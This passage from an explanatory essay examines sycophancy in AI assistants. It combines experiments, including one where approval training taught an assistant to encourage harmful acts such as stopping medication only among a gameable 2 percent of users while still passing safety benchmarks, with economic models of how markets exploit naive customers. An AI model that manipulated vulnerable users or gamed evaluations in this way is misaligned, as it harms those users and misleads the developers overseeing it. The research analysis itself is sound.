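The assistant that targeted 2 percent of users scored no worse than the original. The one trained with safety data scored best of the four, so a developer who relied on these scores would have picked it as the safest, even though the extra data hadn't reduced its harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

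Tests like these can't detect targeted harm unless their prompts contain the cue. Ratings from other settings suggest that training with 2 percent gameable users produced a narrow behaviour. When the assistant was trained on therapy talk with only gameable users, it also became more agreeable about politics, where its mean rating rose from 6.8 to 9.6. After training with 2 percent gameable users, the politics rating was 6.6 and the booking rating stayed at 2.9.

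More recent models also behave differently from one setting to another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments, including negotiations and tasks that the models carried out as agents. They ranked the models in each environment by how often they manipulated others. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship, so a model's rank in one environment was almost no help in predicting its rank in another. The study didn't train models on user approval, so it doesn't test whether other models would learn to target a minority, but it suggests that a single benchmark would be a poor way to find out.

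A judge can do better by reading the assistant's answers to prompts like those used in training. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini as the judge detected overt harm in the therapy and politics settings, but often missed subtler steering in the other two. Only the developer has the training prompts, so outside testers can't easily run the same check.

### How far the results apply

All the ratings in this experiment came from simulated users. They approved of harmful encouragement because they were instructed to, so the results can't show how many real users would. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a small minority of such users, which they consider plausible because some people want validation or focus on the short term. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that users always enjoy, but they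 aimed to show that targeting can emerge, not to estimate how often it would.

They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human judgements led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. They expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about annotators. For the same reason, the study offers little evidence about targeting, though it is good evidence that such training can teach a model to mislead people.

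In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct both wrote the answers and rated them, so the assistant may have learned partly to please Llama rather than people. Gemma models, from a different family, also became harmful under the same kind of simulated feedback, which partly addresses this weakness.

All the models had at most 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, because such methods explore more widely. They couldn't show this with longer conversations, because training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over one or two turns. Larger models may also be better at spotting cues, but their safety training may be harder to undo, and experiments on models this small can't show which effect is stronger.

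The reward was also simpler than one a commercial developer would use. Added signals for correctness or safety might outweigh the approval that harmful answers earn, but in the booking runs an assistant could satisfy a second check and still mislead the user.

Finally, real users don't come with a note describing them as gullible, so to single out 2 percent of them, an assistant would need reliable cues in what people write or in what it has stored about them.

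## How an assistant can tell naive users apart, and who is harmed when it does

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, notes on each simulated user showed which ones were gameable. Firms usually have only weaker signs, such as a customer's education or payment record. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) study what happens when firms use such signs to decide what to offer each customer.

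### Offers that depend on who is naive

Suppose a bank without competitors notices that some customers overdraw more than others. If they overdraw because they value the convenience, the bank profits most by lowering their overdraft fee and charging them more for the account, which they are willing to pay, and total welfare rises. If they overdraw by mistake, they won't pay more for the account, because they don't expect to overdraw. The bank can profit from them only through the overdraft fee, so it raises the fee.

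Heidhues and Kőszegi put numbers on the second possibility. Accounts and overdrafts cost the bank nothing to provide. At a fee of a dollars per dollar overdrawn, sophisticated customers overdraw by 2 − a dollars. Naive customers expect to do the same but overdraw by $2 more, for example because they mistime a bill, and gain nothing from it. If a share n of customers is naive and everyone gets the same offer, the most profitable fee is 2n. A bank that can tell the groups apart charges naive customers $2 and sophisticated customers nothing. Under perfect competition, customers end up with these net benefits:

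| Offer | Fee per dollar overdrawn | Naive customer | Sophisticated customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all, 50% naive | $1.00 | $3.50 | $5.50 |
| Same for all, 2% naive | $0.04 | $4.92 | $5.00 |
| Separate offers | $2 or nothing | $3.00 | $5.00 |

When half the customers are naive, separate offers cost each customer in both groups 50 cents, and the banks gain nothing because competition removes their profit. When 2 percent are naive, each sophisticated customer loses less than a tenth of a cent, but each naive customer loses $1.92. When everyone got the same offer, being rare had protected naive customers, because a high fee would have put everyone else off useful overdrafts.

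In the general model, each firm sets a price that everyone foresees and an additional charge that only naive customers pay. Raising the additional charge creates waste, which economists call a distortion. How better information affects total welfare depends on which sales involve the waste.

If every sale bears the waste, as in the bank example, better information about who is naive usually lowers welfare. When a share n of customers is naive, firms raise the charge until one more dollar of it would create n dollars of waste per customer. If a charge of a creates waste of a²/2, firms set the charge at n and waste is n²/2. Splitting a half-naive population into two equal groups, one 80 percent naive and the other 20 percent, then raises average waste from 0.125 to 0.17. Waste grows faster than the charge, so the increase in one group outweighs the saving in the other. The exact condition for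 this loss is that the first derivative of waste, divided by the second, rises with the charge. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider this a weak requirement.

When waste arises only in sales to sophisticated customers, welfare is highest if the firm knows exactly which customers are naive. On a phone plan with expensive extra minutes, sophisticated customers skip calls they would have enjoyed, while naive customers lose track and make them anyway. A provider that can tell the groups apart gives sophisticated customers unlimited calls and charges naive ones for extra minutes, so nobody skips a worthwhile call. But this measure of welfare treats the naive customers' payments as merely a transfer to the firm. Imperfect information about who is naive can also lower welfare in this case, particularly when few customers are naive.

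If waste occurs only in sales to naive customers, information about who is naive has no effect. A car dealer can offer useless rust-proofing to every buyer, since sophisticated buyers will decline it. The dealer already earns as much as possible from naive buyers without knowing who they are.

#### The credit example

In Heidhues and Kőszegi's main application, naive borrowers expect to repay early but put it off, and lenders lend too much in order to collect more interest. Suppose that when the bill arrives, naive borrowers treat a dollar due later as 80 cents. They will then put off repayment at any interest rate up to 25 percent, so lenders charge 25 percent. Suppose also that the last dollar of a loan of b dollars is worth 1,000/b dollars to the borrower. The best loan is $1,000, where the last dollar is worth exactly one dollar. Lenders instead increase the loan until the last dollar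 is worth only 1 − 0.25n dollars, where n is the share of borrowers who are naive.

If half the borrowers are naive and lenders can't tell who they are, everyone borrows $1,143. If lenders can tell, sophisticated borrowers borrow $1,000 and naive ones $1,333. The average loan rises to $1,167, and the average loss from borrowing too much rises from about $9 to $23.

Naive borrowers nevertheless gain from being identified in this example if lenders compete fiercely. When everyone gets the same offer, a naive borrower pays $286 in interest and gets only $143 back in perks such as cash back, because sophisticated borrowers collect the same perks. With separate offers, the naive borrower pays $333 and gets all of it back. The remaining loss, from borrowing too much, is about $46, compared with a loss of $152 with the shared offer. Being identified can help naive customers when competition returns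 the money to them and the charge doesn't rise much, but they lose under a monopoly.

Heidhues and Kőszegi say there is limited direct evidence that firms discriminate in this way, but they cite two suggestive studies. Umit Gurun and colleagues found that lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated groups. Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar found that credit card offers to less educated people combined low introductory rates with high late fees.

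### What a firm learns from past dealings

A firm can also identify naive customers by seeing who pays a hidden fee. In *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets*, Johnen (2015) models firms that sell the same product in two periods. In the first period, no firm knows which customers are naive. By the second, each firm knows which of its own customers paid the hidden fee, but its rivals don't.

In a simplified version, an account costs 100 to run, the hidden fee is 20, and half the customers are naive. A rival can't target a bank's naive customers alone, because they believe they are sophisticated and respond to the same visible prices as everyone else. The bank charges its sophisticated customers at least 100 and doesn't mind losing them. Any offer below 100 thus brings the rival all the sophisticated customers, who never pay the fee. The rival collects at most 10 in fees per new customer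 on average, so it can't afford to charge less than 90. The bank can match that price for its naive customers, keep them, and earn 90 + 20 − 100 = 10 from each.

Johnen calls this the adverse-attraction effect. Without the private records, competition would return all the fee income to customers through lower prices, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model. The bank's profit on each naive customer in this version is (1 − n) times the fee, so it rises as naive customers become rarer. If 2 percent of customers are naive, the rival can expect only 0.40 in fees per customer, and the bank keeps 19.60 of each 20 fee.

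The records also soften competition for customers in the first period. A firm with no customers loses nothing by explaining the hidden fee to the public, which would eliminate its rivals' profits. Established firms therefore prefer to leave every rival a substantial share of the market. None of this happens if all customers understand their contracts and differ only in what they want, because a rival can then offer several contracts and learn what each customer wants from the one they choose.

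An assistant's stored conversations are private records of a similar kind, and a rival's assistant has to start without them.

### Which market an assistant resembles

Assistants are arguably like the bank, where all customers bear the waste. Because the same parameters produce everyone's answers, flattery learned from some users can spread to all. Users who know that assistants flatter may also distrust sincere praise. Similarly, Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest that a Ryanair passenger may worry about fees throughout the trip, even if they pay none.

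The car dealer analogy describes the harm better once an assistant can use cues to answer naive users differently. If it encourages only naive users to stop their medication, only they relapse. But the conclusion that knowing who is naive makes no difference doesn't carry over, because it depends on sophisticated buyers declining the rust-proofing at no cost to the dealer. Sophisticated users can't decline an answer before they read it, and they rate it down when they dislike it. Those low ratings stop an assistant without a cue from exploiting a small minority.

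An assistant can therefore harm naive users, but sophisticated users can restrain it. The effect of better information about who is naive depends on whether the naive share is large enough for flattering everyone to raise average approval. In the earlier examples, a naive 2 percent were safe until the assistant could use a cue to identify them. For questions about quarrels, where 20 percent were naive, flattering everyone already raised average approval, so a perfect cue would spare the sophisticated 80 percent and leave the naive users no better off. Unlike the borrowers in the credit example, naive users get nothing back in either case, because approval isn't money that competition can return to them.

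### Cues in a single message

The way someone phrases a question can show how willing they are to hear disagreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw undeserved agreement and tested 14 models on them. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2 percent of the time when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement and 14.0 percent when the user seemed open to it.

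Training reinforces this only if people who show the cue also reward agreement more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found signs of this in three datasets of human judgements, where the preference for validating answers was stronger in conversations with unreceptive users. The preference also depended on who was judging. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost by 23.4 percentage points in data from Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. The margin was 3.4 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, and in a dataset that sampled annotators from five countries, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, though the datasets also differ in many other ways. Unreceptive users aren't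 always naive, since some have already weighed the risks and don't want to go over them again.

People also disclose distress or money trouble. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether customer-service assistants use such disclosures against the customer. They recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended, then instructed the model to promote the other. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and its opposite. In one case, an airline customer short of money was choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 samples when it had no sales goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

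Across nine open models, the sales goal led the assistant to use the customer's situation as leverage more often. The increase was 6.7 percentage points larger for distressed customers than for calm ones, and 10.4 points larger for customers short of money than for those who weren't. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these disclosures. The disclosure closest to naivety was admitting to not understanding such things, yet customers who made it faced slightly less leverage than those who claimed to know them well. Having nobody to talk to made no difference.

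This study shows that many models can already turn a disclosed weakness into a selling point when given a reason to. They don't have to, since GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1 percent of replies under any instruction. Because the goal came from the operator's instructions, the study doesn't show that training on approval produces the same behaviour.

Other cues are cruder. Maltbie and Raval (2026), in *Intersectional Sycophancy*, ran 768 conversations with 128 invented users who differed in race, age, gender and confidence, and found that Hispanic users received the most sycophantic replies. The way people reach a model also says something about them, since developers mostly use a programming interface and the public mostly uses an app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent both versions of four assistants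 the same accounts of personal conflicts and measured behaviour such as softening criticism or siding with whoever was asking:

| Assistant | App | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

For three of the four, the public gets more flattering answers than developers do. This may be because companies add instructions to their apps to make them warmer, but the study can't separate this from other differences. Each app treats all its users the same, so this isn't individual targeting, but it shows how a difference between products can expose less technical users to more flattery.

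### Memory, profiles and long conversations

An assistant that remembers its users can draw on far more than one message. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary conversations between 38 American students and a chatbot, about 90 queries per student. They then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

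Each model answered without any context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile distilled from that history. Profiles raised sycophancy by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Full histories raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points for the same models. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with each profile may matter more than the profile's contents. For Llama 4 Scout, histories raised sycophancy by 25 points, while profiles had no significant effect. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.1.

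The team also asked two of the models to describe each student's politics and personality, and the students judged the descriptions. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71 percent of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent. When a model had a student's politics right, its explanations of policy moved closer to that student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. But flattery in the advice task wasn't significantly related to how well the model understood the student's personality, though with 38 students the study could easily have missed a modest link. On this evidence, context made the models more agreeable to people in general, and they adapted to individuals only in how they presented politics.

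Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more evidence that models tailor their agreement to the individual user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The effect was almost the same whether the consequences for the user were moderate or serious, as one would expect if the amount of harm does not affect the reward. But the users were invented people from a public collection, and the team designed each message to tempt a model into agreeing with that particular user, so real profiles may matter less.

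Length alone doesn't explain these results. In the same study, 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions lowered inappropriate agreement by about 1.5 points, while personal conversation of similar length raised it by about 2, even when it came from a different user. In Jain and colleagues' study, however, impersonal conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

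The way a memory system shortens conversations can make a model more likely to adopt a user's mistakes. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and later asked models a question on which that belief would mislead them. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's error. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7 percent of the time when it could read the whole conversation, and 18.1, 34.3 and 41.2 percent of the time with three commercial memory systems. On science and medicine questions, the rates stayed below 4 percent.

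The memory systems tended to store the user's claim and drop the assistant's reply, so the error stayed in memory without its correction. When the user had conceded the mistake during the conversation, the highest rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent. Naive users who never realise their mistake are the least likely to leave a record of conceding it. *PersistBench* (2026) lists other stored details that models tend to echo, including strong beliefs, preferences tied to a person's identity and claims of expertise.

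These experiments show that assistants respond to personal cues and often become more agreeable, but not that they single out naive users as Williams and colleagues' model did. None of the experiments measured whether the people who got more agreement were also the ones who would reward it most or be harmed most by it.

### The same cues in honest advice

An assistant needs many of the same cues to give good advice. If its memory recorded an earlier relapse, it could warn the user who wants to stop taking medication about that relapse instead of reciting general risks. If it knew students' family incomes, it could mention Pell Grants only to those who qualify. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, memories of correct beliefs led a model to correct 72 to 87 percent of its wrong answers on moral questions and 38 to 43 percent on science questions.

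GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, used a customer's disclosed weakness to protect them. When told to sell seat selection, it advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for it. When it had a sales goal, it used customers' situations as leverage less often if they were short of money than if they weren't. Hiding the disclosure from the model would also have removed this protection, which limits what restrictions on personalization can achieve.

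A bank customer who often overdraws may value the service or may keep making mistakes, and the bank should treat the two differently. Similarly, a user who asks for encouragement may have discussed the risks with a doctor and need the resolve to go on, or may never have heard of the risks. Both users are likely to press thumbs up when they are encouraged, so an assistant can't learn from their ratings alone which of them to warn.

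## Whether competition between assistants protects naive users

Users can leave an assistant that gives them bad advice, and in most markets the threat of losing customers helps keep sellers honest. One reason this can fail is Gabaix and Laibson's curse of debiasing, in which a firm that explains a hidden charge teaches naive customers to avoid it and gains nothing. In their model, competition at least returns the hidden revenue to customers through lower visible prices, but this can't happen when the assistant is already free.

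### When the visible price can't fall

*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies a market where the visible price has a floor. All firms sell the same product. Naive customers compare only the visible prices, but every buyer also pays an unavoidable hidden charge. Any firm can reveal all firms' hidden charges to every customer at no cost.

Suppose the product costs 10 to supply, the hidden charge can be at most 20, and the visible price can't go below zero. Without that floor, firms would cut the visible price to −10 and make no profit. Because they have to stop at zero, they earn 10 on each customer, and customers pay 20 for something worth, say, 12 to them.

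A firm that wants more customers can now compete only on the hidden charge, and customers won't notice a cut unless the firm explains the charge. But then they learn that the product costs more than it is worth to them, and they will pay at most 12. At that price the firm could win the whole market, but it would earn 2 per customer instead of 10. Revealing the charge is therefore unprofitable when

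market share × profit per deceived customer ≥ profit per informed customer

With four equal firms, the left side is 10/4, or 2.5, which is more than 2, so none of them reveals the charge. With six firms it is about 1.7, so one of them reveals the charge and the deception ends. Deception also earns less as the share of sophisticated customers grows, because they refuse to pay 20 for something worth 12. With four firms, one reveals the charge once more than a fifth of customers are sophisticated.

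Competition does not protect naive customers if the product is worth less than it costs to supply. If customers valued it at 9 and it cost 10 to supply, no informed customer would pay enough to cover the cost, so a firm that told the truth could not sell it without a loss. The deception therefore survives with any number of firms and any share of sophisticated customers.

A better product in the same market can have the same effect. Suppose firms also sell a product with no hidden charge that costs 10 to supply and is worth 15 to customers. Competition brings its price down to 10, so sophisticated customers buy it and gain 5. Naive customers choose the other product, which looks free, because they expect to gain 12 from it. If a firm revealed the hidden charge, they would switch to the better product, on which nobody makes a profit. So no firm has a reason to reveal it, whether there are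 six firms or sixty. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that bad products can stay profitable because better ones exist.

A firm that can supply the better product at a lower cost than its rivals might still tell deceived customers the truth. If it can supply that product for 9 while its rivals need 10, it earns 1 on each customer it wins over. It gains from telling the truth if it serves less than a tenth of the deceived customers, because it then has little profit from deception to lose. Heidhues and colleagues say that Vanguard, which specialises in cheap index funds, may make limited attempts to educate investors for this reason.

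### How far a free assistant fits

Many assistants have a free version, and companies have a good reason not to lower the visible price below zero by paying users. Heidhues and colleagues argue that if a credit card company paid people to take its card, the extra customers would be people who take the money and never use the card. Paying people to chat with an assistant would similarly attract people, and programs, that chat only for the payment.

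The comparison with hidden charges fits assistants less well. A bank collects the overdraft fees that its customers pay, but a developer collects nothing when a user stops taking medication. It gains only if users who enjoy an answer come back more often and then see advertisements or subscribe. The developer's gain from deception is therefore the revenue from the extra use a flattering assistant gets compared with an honest one, and that difference in use could be small.

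Besides competing on price, companies can raise the limits on free use or give free users a stronger model, which would return some of the revenue from flattery to users. Sophisticated users would benefit too, so revenue can produce a cross-subsidy even though approval in training does not.

The largest difference from the model is that an honest assistant can also be profitable. In the model, competition has removed the profit on the better product, so no firm wants to send customers to it. If an honest assistant is also free and each user is worth something to its developer, the developer could profit from the users it wins by exposing a rival's flattery. An honest developer would be in Vanguard's position, with the most to gain if few of its own users came for flattery.

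But in the model, telling the truth costs a firm nothing and convinces everyone. Heidhues and colleagues show that if it costs the firm anything, profitable deception becomes the only stable outcome wherever it was possible without that cost. It is also harder to persuade someone that a comforting answer was bad advice than to explain a fee. Users who are persuaded can go to any honest assistant, including one whose maker paid nothing to persuade them.

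Targeting makes the exploitation even harder to expose. In the model, sophisticated and naive customers buy different products, which anyone can compare. But a single assistant can use cues about its users to give honest answers to some and exploitative answers to others. Journalists, rivals and the sophisticated users whose opinions other people trust would probably all get the honest answers.

### Choosing advisers by anecdote

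Spiegler (2006), in *The market for quacks*, describes a market in which customers rely only on anecdotes. Every healer is a quack, and patients are equally likely to recover whether or not they buy a treatment. Patients who understood this would buy nothing, but each one hears only a single story about each quack and another about someone who did nothing. Szech (2011), in *Welfare in Markets where Consumers Rely on Word of Mouth*, explains that these patients act as if some healers always succeed and others never do. They go to the cheapest quack with a success story, unless the person who did nothing also recovered.

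Suppose 20 percent of patients recover and recovery is worth 100 to each. A quack who charges the full 100 sells only to patients who heard one success story, about that quack. With five quacks, the chance of this is 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 6.6 percent, so the quack earns about 6.6 per patient in the market. Other quacks charge less and sell to more people, but in equilibrium every price they use earns the same. The five together therefore take about 33 per patient for worthless treatments. For q quacks and a recovery rate of r, the formula is

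average loss per patient = 100 × q × r × (1 − r)^q

| Quacks | Patients who buy a treatment | Average price paid | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 2 | 29% | 89 | 26 |
| 5 | 54% | 61 | 33 |
| 10 | 71% | 30 | 21 |
| 20 | 79% | 6 | 5 |

As quacks multiply, more patients hear at least one success story, so more of them buy. Competition also pushes the price down. The increase in buying has the stronger effect when there are few quacks, and the lower price does when there are many, so the loss rises and then falls.

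The eventual improvement comes entirely from lower prices. Free assistants have no price to cut, and their naive users lose by following bad advice, not by paying for it. The relevant figures for these users are in the second column of the table, which only rises. If advice spread in this way, more assistants would lead more people to follow bad advice, with nothing to offset the harm.

Sellers can also avoid price competition by differing from one another. Spiegler found that quacks choose treatments that are as different as possible, and Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, explains why using a market of forecasters who guess the winners of horse races. A customer remembers one past race and hires the cheapest forecaster who got it right. Two forecasters who always name the same horse are right about the same races, so they have to compete on price. If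 they name different horses, only one can have been right about the race the customer remembers. With ten horses and up to ten forecasters, they all name different horses in almost every race and charge the full value of a correct forecast. The price falls to zero only when there are at least 20 forecasters. Assistants with distinct personalities could similarly each collect their own success stories and admirers.

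Real advisers also differ in quality, and Szech extends the model to healers who do cure people, some more often than others. In one equilibrium, better healers charge more. Patients pick the cheapest healer they have heard a good story about, so they end up with the worst of those recommended to them. As the number of healers grows, the benefit to patients falls towards zero. If healers' cure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the benefit starts to fall once there are more than three healers.

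This problem should be smaller for free assistants, because none is cheaper than the others. Patients who chose at random among many recommended healers would on average get one who cures two-thirds of patients, compared with half if they ignored the stories. Word of mouth would then favour good advisers, provided the stories are about results. But a story about an assistant is more likely to be about how helpful a conversation felt, and if so, word of mouth favours the same answers as thumbs-up ratings do.

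In *But Can't We Get the Same Thing with a Standard Model?*, Spiegler (2011) argues that economists shouldn't reject a model just because rational customers could behave in the same way. Economists often raise this objection to models like his. Patients might buy treatments because they enjoy the attention, for example, in which case they lose nothing. For assistants, the objection is right about users who know they are being flattered and like it, but those users aren't naive.

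### Leaving and telling others

The argument that competition protects users is that they can judge an assistant by more than anecdotes. Many use one every day and can see whether the code it writes runs or the restaurant it recommends exists. If the results are bad, they can switch to another assistant and tell their friends. A developer whose assistant is known for flattery might lose programmers as well as people seeking advice.

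How well competition protects naive users depends on what users can find out. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish experience goods such as wine, whose quality buyers learn by consuming them, from credence goods, where the seller still knows more than the buyer and may provide too much or too little treatment. A working program is an experience good, but advice about whether to stop a medication is closer to a credence good, because a user who relapses can't tell whether they would have relapsed anyway.

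Even when customers learn from experience, reputation doesn't remove all bad sellers. *Experts and quacks* (Sandford, 2010) models customers who can't tell experts from quacks at first but learn about a firm by dealing with it repeatedly. Firms decide whether to invest in expertise. Some quacks always remain, because if every firm were an expert, customers would have little reason to leave after a bad result, and firms would then have little reason to invest in expertise.

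In Sandford's model, the share of experts falls as switching becomes harder, and an assistant that remembers its users makes switching harder. Customers' patience can raise or lower that share. Patient customers forgive mistakes, which makes expertise less necessary, but they also stay longer, which makes them more valuable to keep.

### What people prefer when they ask about a quarrel

Whether users leave a flattering assistant also depends on how much they like it. The Stanford experiments on personal conflict, in which flattered participants were less willing to apologise, are directly relevant. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

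Cheng and colleagues' 2025 version describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where a Reddit community had judged them wrong, and read either a flattering or a frank answer. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a frank chatbot over eight rounds. The flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the frank one endorsed them less often.

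In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more willing to use the assistant again. But those who had discussed their own conflict with the flattering chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale.

These figures give a rough idea of how many users would have to notice the harm before flattery lost the company more users than it gained. If stated willingness to return translated directly into use, flattery would bring back 13 percent more users than frankness. The company would still have more users unless over about 11.5 percent of all those who returned after flattery later noticed the harm and left. Stated intentions probably overstate what people do, which would lower the threshold. But someone whose quarrel drags on after a flattering conversation is more convinced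 of being right, and may well blame the other person instead of the assistant.

If users who ask about quarrels choose in this way, a frank assistant would lose them to a flattering one. Competition would then reward the same answers that training on approval rewards.

### What people prefer when they have a decision to make

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. Participants might, for example, choose how much money to share with a stranger or invest in stocks, or estimate someone's tax bill. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30.

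Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once or chatted for up to four minutes with one of two versions of an AI adviser. The ordinary version had instructions meant to match the style of products such as ChatGPT. The other was also told to help participants feel confident about their leaning. Both versions were sycophantic, as 62 percent of the considerations the ordinary version raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic one.

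The ordinary adviser brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without advice, the two groups' average decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much decisions typically vary). The ordinary adviser narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, while the more sycophantic adviser left it almost unchanged. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had expected the groups to end up further apart, as they should if flattery pushes people towards extremes.

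The likely reason is that even slanted advice contains information. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary adviser improved participants' accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Groups also moved closer together in conversations where the adviser stated more facts or raised more points against the participant's leaning.

Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic adviser either. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. On average, 65 percent wanted the same adviser again for a later task. That share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic adviser than for the less sycophantic one, though this difference could be due to chance. All three differences are small, and the choice of model mattered more. Participants were about 5 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

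Participants may have marked the more sycophantic adviser down because it was less informative, rather than because they minded the praise. It stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested what the market offers by sending the 60 standard opening messages (30 tasks, each with two leanings) to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as their more sycophantic adviser. One-sidedness showed no significant trend from 2024 onwards. They conclude that neither companies nor users are pushing assistants towards greater sycophancy.

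### Reconciling the two experiments

The experiments start from different levels of flattery:

| | Cheng and colleagues | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* |
|---|---|---|
| Less flattering version | Frank, in line with human judgement | Similar to ordinary products |
| More flattering version | Similar to ordinary products | More flattering than any of 102 models |
| Subject | Personal conflicts | 30 mostly economic decisions |
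| Effect of more flattery on wanting the assistant again | 13% higher | 1.5 points lower |
| Comparison with using no AI | No | Yes |

Both results can be true if people like some flattery but not too much. Demand would then rise as an assistant went from frank to ordinary, and fall slightly if it became more flattering than that. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set flattery close to the level users like best. If so, competition would stop assistants from becoming ever more flattering, but a company that made its assistant frank would lose users.

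The peak may be higher for some subjects than for others. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number, while someone who has just fought with a sibling may want agreement more than information. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more interested in talking to the AI about a task when it had a correct answer and less interested when it raised moral questions. Neither experiment varied flattery across the full range on both kinds of subject, so the curve is a guess that combines two separate pieces of evidence.

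The findings on harm are also compatible. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to apologise after using a flattering assistant than after using a frank one. This doesn't show whether they would have been more willing with no AI at all. Conlon and Schwardmann included people who decided without AI, and found that an ordinary assistant can be sycophantic and still bring opposite-leaning people closer together. They accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity is at stake, with conflict and politics as possible examples.

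The studies also measured demand differently. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do. Conlon and Schwardmann had participants make a choice that would take effect for one in a hundred of them, which is better evidence, though the stakes were tiny. Both studies measured demand soon after the conversation, before anyone could have experienced the consequences.

### What the averages can hide

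All of these results are averages, and a small naive minority hardly affects an average. Suppose 2 percent of users were 20 percentage points more likely to want the more sycophantic adviser again, and everyone else was 1.9 points less likely. The average would still fall by about 1.5 points, as it did in the experiment. A company would lose users if it gave the extra flattery to everyone, but would raise the average by 0.4 points if it gave it only to the 2 percent.

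The narrower gap between opposite-leaning people is also an average, so it could include a minority whom the advice pushed further apart. If advice pushed 2 percent of participants a full standard deviation further apart and drew the rest together by 0.245, the gap would still narrow by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann found no kind of task in which the ordinary adviser drove people apart on average, but it may still have driven a few people apart.

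The test of 102 models has a similar limitation. The 60 opening messages described a task and a leaning, but not the person asking. A model that flattered only people who seemed lonely or eager for reassurance would have looked the same as one that treated everyone alike. The flat trend is therefore evidence about how assistants treat users in general, but only weak evidence about whether they target particular kinds of users.

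When users ask about personal conflicts, many of them may be at risk. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the effects of flattery barely changed after accounting for personality, demographics and attitudes towards AI. In these conversations, competition might therefore reward assistants for flattering a large share of users, with no need to identify a vulnerable minority.

Conlon and Schwardmann's data hint that infrequent users are more naive. The ordinary adviser drew people together less if they used AI tools less than once a week, which fits the model in which naive users underestimate how much an adviser slants its advice. Frequent users may have learned to expect flattery and discount it.

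But infrequent users also found the conversations much less useful and enjoyable, by more than 0.4 standard deviations on each measure. They may have paid less attention to the advice, which would also have reduced its influence on them. Asking participants how slanted they expected the advice to be would help separate the two explanations.

If infrequent users are more naive, competition may do little to protect them. Companies gain most from keeping people who use an assistant every day, and this evidence suggests those people are better judges of its advice. A company loses little revenue when someone who asks its assistant one important question a year leaves.

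## Whether sophisticated users protect the rest, and whether naive users learn

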